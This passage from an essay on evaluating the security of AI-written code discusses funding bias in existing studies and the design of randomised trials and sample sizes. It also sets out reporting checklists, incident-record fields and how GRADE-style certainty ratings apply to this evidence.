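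A company can make almost any claim about risk testable by naming a population, an outcome, a time limit and a threshold. For example, it might claim that a professional tester given two days can break into at least 30 percent of the web applications built on a particular AI platform. An independent team could choose 200 of those applications at random and, with the owners' permission, attack them. If the testers broke into 20, the rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 15 percent, and the claim would be wrong. The other 180 applications might still contain flaws, but the claim covered only what a tester could do in two days.

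### Looking for a funding effect in research on AI-written code

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers can measure the funding effect because most trial reports declare who paid and trials in the same field are often similar enough to combine. Research on AI-written code meets neither condition well.

A test of whether funding influences results would start with one narrow question, such as whether AI-written code has more security flaws than human-written code. One person would record who paid for each study, who employed the researchers and which result would benefit them. Another would classify the results without knowing who published them. Mixing questions would spoil the test, because security companies often measure how many tasks models fail, while academics often compare models with people.

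Nine comparisons of AI-written and human-written code show how far the literature is from supporting such a test:

| Study | From a seller of review or security tools? | Main unit | Main conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Yes | Pull requests | Worse |
| Apiiro | Yes | Findings per month | Worse |
| Perry and colleagues | No | Answers to tasks | Worse |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | No | Functions | Worse in Python and Java |
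| Sandoval and colleagues | No | Lines of code | No large harm |
| Asare and colleagues | No | Known human mistakes | Not as bad as people |
| Mousavi and colleagues | No | Programs | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | No | Applications | No significant difference |
| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* | No | Lines of code | Fewer alerts overall |

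Both company studies found AI-written code worse, as did two of the other seven studies. A funding effect would produce this pattern, but even if funding had no influence, both company studies would be among the four unfavourable ones one time in six. The units of measurement could also explain it, since flaws per pull request and flaws per month both rise when AI helps people write more code. The table includes no study by a seller of coding models, and the grants and shareholdings behind the other seven studies still need checking.

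Detecting an effect as large as the one Cochrane found in medicine would take many more studies. If half of independent studies found AI-written code worse, an effect of that size would raise the share to 67 percent among studies by security companies. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold) would take about 130 studies in each group. A handful of studies would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the passive smoking reviews.

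A better approach is to copy Oostrom and have organisations with different interests run the same test. The closest example is SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents that academics created and Endor Labs, which sells security tools, later repeated. Endor Labs gave Claude Sonnet 4 a joint score four points lower than the academics did, a difference that suits its business. But chance would produce a typical difference of about 3 points, and the other three results that Endor Labs repeated were also within four points of the originals. A large funding effect on this benchmark is therefore unlikely.

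### Using a company's figures

Ignoring everything companies publish would remove much of the evidence about private code. Apiiro can examine its customers' repositories, which university researchers usually can't. Similarly, Netscout can see attacks that no university detects. Companies can also afford to repeat a test for years, as Veracode has done.

A funder's financial interest in a result is a reason to check the figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. There is also no standard adjustment for this interest. Oostrom's 49 percent is for psychiatric drugs, so dividing CodeRabbit's ratio by 1.49 would be meaningless.

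Results that go against the publisher's interest, such as Veracode's announcement that the average pass rate had risen to 62 percent, deserve somewhat more trust. But a company can also benefit from looking impartial. The tobacco company Philip Morris chose which research projects to fund partly by whether they would improve its credibility.

Outsiders can check a company's private data without seeing it. Hiesgen and colleagues sent Netscout and Akamai a list of attack targets that university systems had observed, and the companies reported how many also appeared in their own records. Researchers could do something similar with code by giving a company a fixed set of detection rules to run on its customers' repositories. The company would return only the number of matches and lines of code for AI-written and human-written code, so the customers' code would stay private. The researchers would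 still have to trust the company to run the rules as supplied, but they could send the same rules to several companies, including one that sells coding models, and compare the results.

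## Designing and reporting a study that could settle the question

In the experiments on AI and code security, developers completed set exercises and researchers assessed their answers. The studies of real projects examined code that people used, but couldn't show what the same teams would have written without AI. A better study would randomly assign real tasks to be done with or without AI, then follow the resulting code after release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has used much of this method to measure how AI affects developers' speed.

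### METR's two trials

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The finished code went through the project's normal review.

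The researchers fixed the tasks before assigning them because AI can lead people to write longer code, or split their work into more pull requests, without getting more done. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. They took 34 percent longer on average than the other tasks, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19 percent. In a security trial, researchers could record beforehand whether each task involves passwords or input from strangers, and adjust for that.

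Only 3 of 54 screen recordings showed developers using AI when it was forbidden, and developers chose not to use it in about 16 percent of the recorded tasks that allowed it. The 19 percent is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to permit it.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these results very weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do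 without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant admits they didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

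Missing tasks could also distort a security trial. Suppose AI raises the flaw rate by 10 percentage points on 200 large tasks and has no effect on 800 small ones, for an average increase of 2 points. If developers keep 150 of the large tasks out of the trial, the measured average increase would be only about 0.6 points (50 × 10 / 850).

### The security trial

Before starting, the researchers should define the number they want to estimate. A good choice is the percentage of AI-assigned tasks whose merged code contains at least one new, confirmed vulnerability, minus the same percentage for tasks assigned to people working without AI. This measures the code after review and excludes flaws that were already in the program.

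The denominator should be all assigned tasks rather than lines of code, because AI changes how many lines people write. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI.

Code that nobody merges can't add a flaw, so unfinished tasks lower a group's flaw rate per assigned task. One developer in METR's second trial finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Suppose 10 percent of finished tasks are flawed in both groups, but developers finish 95 percent of the tasks assigned with AI and 75 percent of those assigned without it. The flaw rates per assigned task would be 9.5 percent with AI and 7.5 percent without it. Researchers should therefore also report the share of assigned tasks that ended in working code with no confirmed flaw.

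**Choosing and assigning tasks.** The researchers would recruit perhaps ten organisations of different sizes and industries. Managers would supply every task in the work queue for a fixed period, so that developers couldn't choose which to submit. A computer would randomly assign each task either to a named coding agent, with a fixed model version and settings, or to developers working without AI tools. Tasks that change the same files should go to the same group, because agents tend to copy unsafe code they find nearby. METR suggests short, intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to keep more people in the trial. The researchers should still report how many people and tasks they lost.

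Colleagues and automated tools would check the code as usual, and the researchers would save copies from before and after review. Reviewers might remove most of the extra flaws in one group's code, and the researchers would need both copies to see this. Becker and colleagues note that merged code in their projects rarely contained mistakes, so a trial limited to such carefully reviewed projects might find few flaws in either group.

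**Assessment.** Two security specialists would examine each change without knowing who or what wrote it, and confirm each suspected flaw by attacking a running copy of the program. The researchers would first remove names, AI signatures and commit messages, and put all the code through the same automatic formatter. They should also ask the specialists to guess which changes involved AI. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

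Mousavi and colleagues had two reviewers judge every program independently because automated tools made too many errors. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is perfect), but they were judging the use of two specific programming interfaces. Agreement will probably be lower when assessors have to search for any kind of flaw. Agreement also doesn't measure how many flaws both assessors missed. To estimate that, the researchers could plant known flaws in some of the copies and count how many the assessors find.

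For a year after release, the organisations would link every security report, fix and incident to the task that produced the affected code. Testers would spend equal time attacking features from each group, so that extra attention to AI-written code couldn't inflate its vulnerability count. Even a large trial would probably record too few real attacks to compare the groups. If it produced 154 vulnerabilities and attackers exploited 1.4 percent of them, the rate VulnCheck reports for published vulnerabilities, only about two would be exploited.

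### How many tasks it needs

Suppose 10 percent of tasks done without AI are flawed, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15 percent. They choose the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent tasks needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

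= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 683, rounded up.

However, tasks by the same developer aren't independent, because a careless person may make similar mistakes in several of them. Suppose each developer does ten tasks, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.1. If each developer does all ten tasks with AI or all ten without it, the trial needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many tasks. That is about 1,300 tasks, or 130 developers, per group.

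If each developer instead does five tasks with AI and five without, the comparison is within the same person. The correlation then reduces the number of tasks needed per group to 683 × (1 − 0.1), or about 615. The trial would need 123 developers in all instead of 260, if AI affects everyone's flaw rate by a similar amount. The disadvantage is that developers may learn something from the AI tool and use it in the tasks they do without it.

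| Flaw rates to tell apart | Independent tasks per group | If each developer works only one way | If each developer works both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 370 | 180 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,300 | 610 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 7,300 | 3,500 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 7,300 | 3,400 |

Becker and colleagues needed only 246 tasks, partly because they could measure a completion time for every task, whereas most tasks contain no vulnerability. With the same number of tasks, a security trial would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of tasks with a vulnerability.

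Assessors' mistakes also increase the number of tasks needed. If assessors catch 80 percent of flawed tasks and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound ones, true rates of 10 and 15 percent will appear as 12.5 and 16.25 percent. The trial would then need about 1,370 independent tasks per group, twice as many as with perfect assessors. Without the false alarms, it would need about 880, even if the assessors still missed a fifth of the flawed tasks. It is therefore worth paying someone to confirm each reported flaw.

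### Cost, confidentiality and changing tools

According to *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (2013), many researchers consider experiments with people too risky and difficult, because the results might be inconclusive or negative. A security trial would also be expensive. At $150 an hour and two hours per task, as in METR's first trial, paying developers for 1,230 tasks would cost $369,000. Two assessors each spending an hour on every task at the same rate would cost another $369,000. But organisations would have paid for the development work anyway, so most of the extra cost would be for assessment. Companies that sell coding models and companies that sell scanners could share the extra cost, since they have opposite interests in the result.

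Confidentiality is easier to handle, because the assessors can work on the organisations' own computers. The researchers would publish one row of results per task, without the source code, and describe each flaw only after the code's owners had fixed it. They should agree in writing beforehand that no organisation or sponsor can block publication.

The release of new models is a more serious difficulty. Developers could finish ten two-hour tasks within a few weeks, but recruitment and assessment would take longer, and the tool might be out of date before the results appeared. The best solution is to keep the trial running and add new tools as they are released. Researchers should compare each tool's results only with work done without AI in the same weeks, since the organisations' projects and staff will also change.

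If too few developers are willing to work without AI, the trial could compare two ways of using it, such as an agent with and without a separate security check. The result would probably be more useful to a team that plans to keep using AI, though it wouldn't show whether code written with AI is riskier than code written without it.

### Cheaper designs

A company can stagger its adoption of an AI tool and draw lots to decide which teams get it first. Every team eventually gets the tool, so this should meet less resistance than a ban. Until then, researchers can compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting, as long as the company's scanners and review rules stay the same.

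This design would need about 56 teams in each group to tell 10 percent from 15 percent, if each team does 30 tasks and the results within a team have a correlation of 0.05. Measuring the same teams before and after adoption would reduce that number. Data on this scale already exist. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes Faros AI records covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In those records, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster than the developers' gains from AI, but the records don't count security flaws separately.

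Companies won't always agree to random assignment. SIGSOFT, the Association for Computing Machinery's software engineering group, publishes a set of research standards that includes *The General Standard* and a standard for experiments with people. The experiment standard accepts studies without random assignment if the researchers justify the choice and explain how they dealt with differences between the groups.

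**Paired tasks.** Two developers of similar experience build the same feature from the same starting code, one with AI and one without, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in their results. Suppose both developers write a flaw in 4 percent of tasks, only the one with AI does in 11 percent, and only the one without AI does in 6 percent. About 530 pairs would then be enough to detect the difference. The drawback is that every feature has to be paid for twice. Having one person build both versions would be worse, because that person would already know the task the second time.

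**Random audits.** Outsiders can check a company's figures by inspecting a random sample of its code, including code that its scanner didn't flag. Suppose a scanner flags 1,500 of 10,000 changes. The auditors inspect 200 flagged changes and find that 100 are really flawed, then inspect 200 unflagged changes and find 6. The estimated total is

1,500 × 0.50 + 8,500 × 0.03 = 1,005,

or about 10 percent of changes instead of the reported 15. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 12 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged changes, so any further inspections should start there. Auditing AI-written and human-written changes separately would allow a comparison, but wouldn't show that AI caused the difference.

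### What a report should disclose

A well-designed study is of limited use if readers can't tell what the researchers did. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, describe an attempt to reproduce papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and came with their research materials. Only five sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

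Three existing sets of guidance cover most of what a report on AI-written code needs, but each leaves something out:

- Baltes and colleagues have the most detailed advice on AI, including the model's exact version and settings, the date, the prompts and the number of repeated runs. They ask researchers to check AI judges against people, but their checklist has no item on a static analyser's error rates or on funding.
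- SIGSOFT treats a justified sample size as essential in experiments with people, but registering the plan in advance as merely desirable. Its lists for experiments and benchmarks don't mention hiding the author's identity from assessors or disclosing who paid.
- Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give 30 items for reports of randomised trials in medicine. These include blinding, funding, the funder's role and access to data, but nothing specific to AI models or code analysis.

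Hopewell and colleagues warn that their CONSORT checklist is neither a guide to designing trials nor a measure of their quality, so a company could disclose everything and still have run a bad study. But reporting does seem to improve when journals endorse the checklist. In a review covering 16,604 trials, journals that endorsed it had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items, although the endorsement may not have been the cause.

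The following checklist combines the most useful parts of all three and adds the missing item on detection errors. It suits benchmarks and company reports. The example entries are invented.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The full list that the sample came from, how the researchers chose from it, and what they excluded | All 4,210 changes merged in March; 400 chosen at random; none excluded |
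| Unit and denominator | What counts as one flaw or one failure, and the total | Changes with at least one confirmed vulnerability, out of 400 |
| Model and settings | Exact model and agent versions, settings, prompts and dates | Agent version 2.4, default settings, 3 to 9 June; prompts attached |
| Detector errors | Sensitivity and specificity on similar code, for AI and human code separately | AI code: 74% and 93%; human code: 70% and 94%; 300 programs of each checked by hand |
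| Results per task | One row for each task and run, including failures | A file with 400 rows |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval that allows for related tasks | 13%, with an interval of 9 to 17% |
| Funding | Who paid, what they sell, and what they could change | A scanner company paid and saw the draft, but couldn't alter it |
| Access to data | What outsiders can get, and how | Results public; code open to auditors on site |

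On results per task, SIGSOFT lists collecting only combined figures, without keeping the raw ones, among the bad practices in benchmarking.

### What an incident record should contain

Trials won't capture rare failures, so researchers will still depend on organisations' incident records. A useful record would include the fields below. The example incident is invented, but it uses Veracode's test case of an SQL query built by joining strings.

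| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dates when the flaw was written, released, found and fixed | 3 March, 10 March, 2 June, 3 June |
| Type of weakness | SQL injection (CWE-89) |
| Commits that introduced and fixed it | Links to both |
| Author of the faulty lines | AI, a person, both or unknown; here, AI |
| Tool and model version | Name and exact version, or unknown |
| Evidence of authorship | The agent's saved session log |
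| Review before release | One colleague approved it; the scanner gave no warning |
| How someone found it | A customer's security test |
| Exposure | Anyone could reach the form on the public website |
| Evidence of an attack | None in the server logs, which go back 30 days |
| Harm | None known |
| Who checked this record | An outside investigator |

The authorship field must allow "unknown", or people will guess. Organisations should fill in the same form for flaws in code that people wrote without AI, so that researchers can compare the two. Recording how someone found each flaw would help researchers tell whether a rise in reported flaws comes from more flaws or more searching.

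To calculate a rate, researchers would also need the number of AI-written and human-written changes released in the same period. Coding agents can keep session logs that would help, but organisations must decide to save them before an incident occurs.

### Rating a whole body of evidence

Even a very good trial would cover only certain tools and organisations, so readers would still have to weigh it against other studies. Medical researchers often do this with GRADE, a method that rates how certain the evidence is about a particular outcome. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* gives four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. There are five reasons to lower the rating, each by one or two levels:

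- **Risk of bias:** the studies' methods could have produced a misleading result, for example because assessors knew which code came from AI.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval is so wide that its two ends would lead to different decisions.
- **Inconsistency:** similar studies get clearly different results.
- **Indirectness:** the studies tested other tools or people, or measured something else, such as scanner alerts instead of vulnerabilities.
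- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may be missing.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates publication bias with 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive, so 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive. Researchers could discover this only because the trials were registered. Companies that study AI-written code have no such register, so nobody knows how many comparisons they leave unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* recommends suspecting publication bias when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

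A possible bias doesn't always justify a lower rating. For example, undisclosed AI use in the "human" group usually makes the measured gap too small, so that problem alone wouldn't weaken a finding that AI-written code has more flaws.

Observational evidence can also be rated higher for three reasons, one of which is a large effect. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising the rating by one level if the risk is more than twice as high or less than half as high, and by two levels for a fivefold difference. This applies only to well-conducted studies, so CodeRabbit's figure of 2.74 for cross-site scripting wouldn't qualify just because it is above two.

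Another reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more exposure goes with a larger effect, but a third factor that rises with exposure can produce the same pattern. Studies once found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. Deadline pressure could similarly explain the link in Checkmarx's survey between AI use and shipping known vulnerabilities.

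The rating can also rise if the remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller. For example, if AI users had more security training than other developers and still wrote more flaws, training couldn't explain the result.

Benchmarks don't fit neatly into GRADE, because most test AI without a human comparison. The closest medical equivalent is a study in which every patient gets the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues would almost always rate such a study very low as evidence of a treatment's effect. They make an exception for harms that hardly ever happen without the treatment, such as a bowel perforation within 30 days of a colonoscopy. A few failures of AI-written code may qualify for a similar exception. People rarely make up the name of a software package and then try to install it, so a count of how often models do this is informative without a human baseline.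 A count of SQL injection flaws does need a baseline, because people were writing code with these flaws long before AI.

GRADE still requires judgement, and two careful people can rate the same evidence differently. But they have to give their reasons, so a reader can see whether they disagree about the size of a bias, the relevance of an old model or something else.
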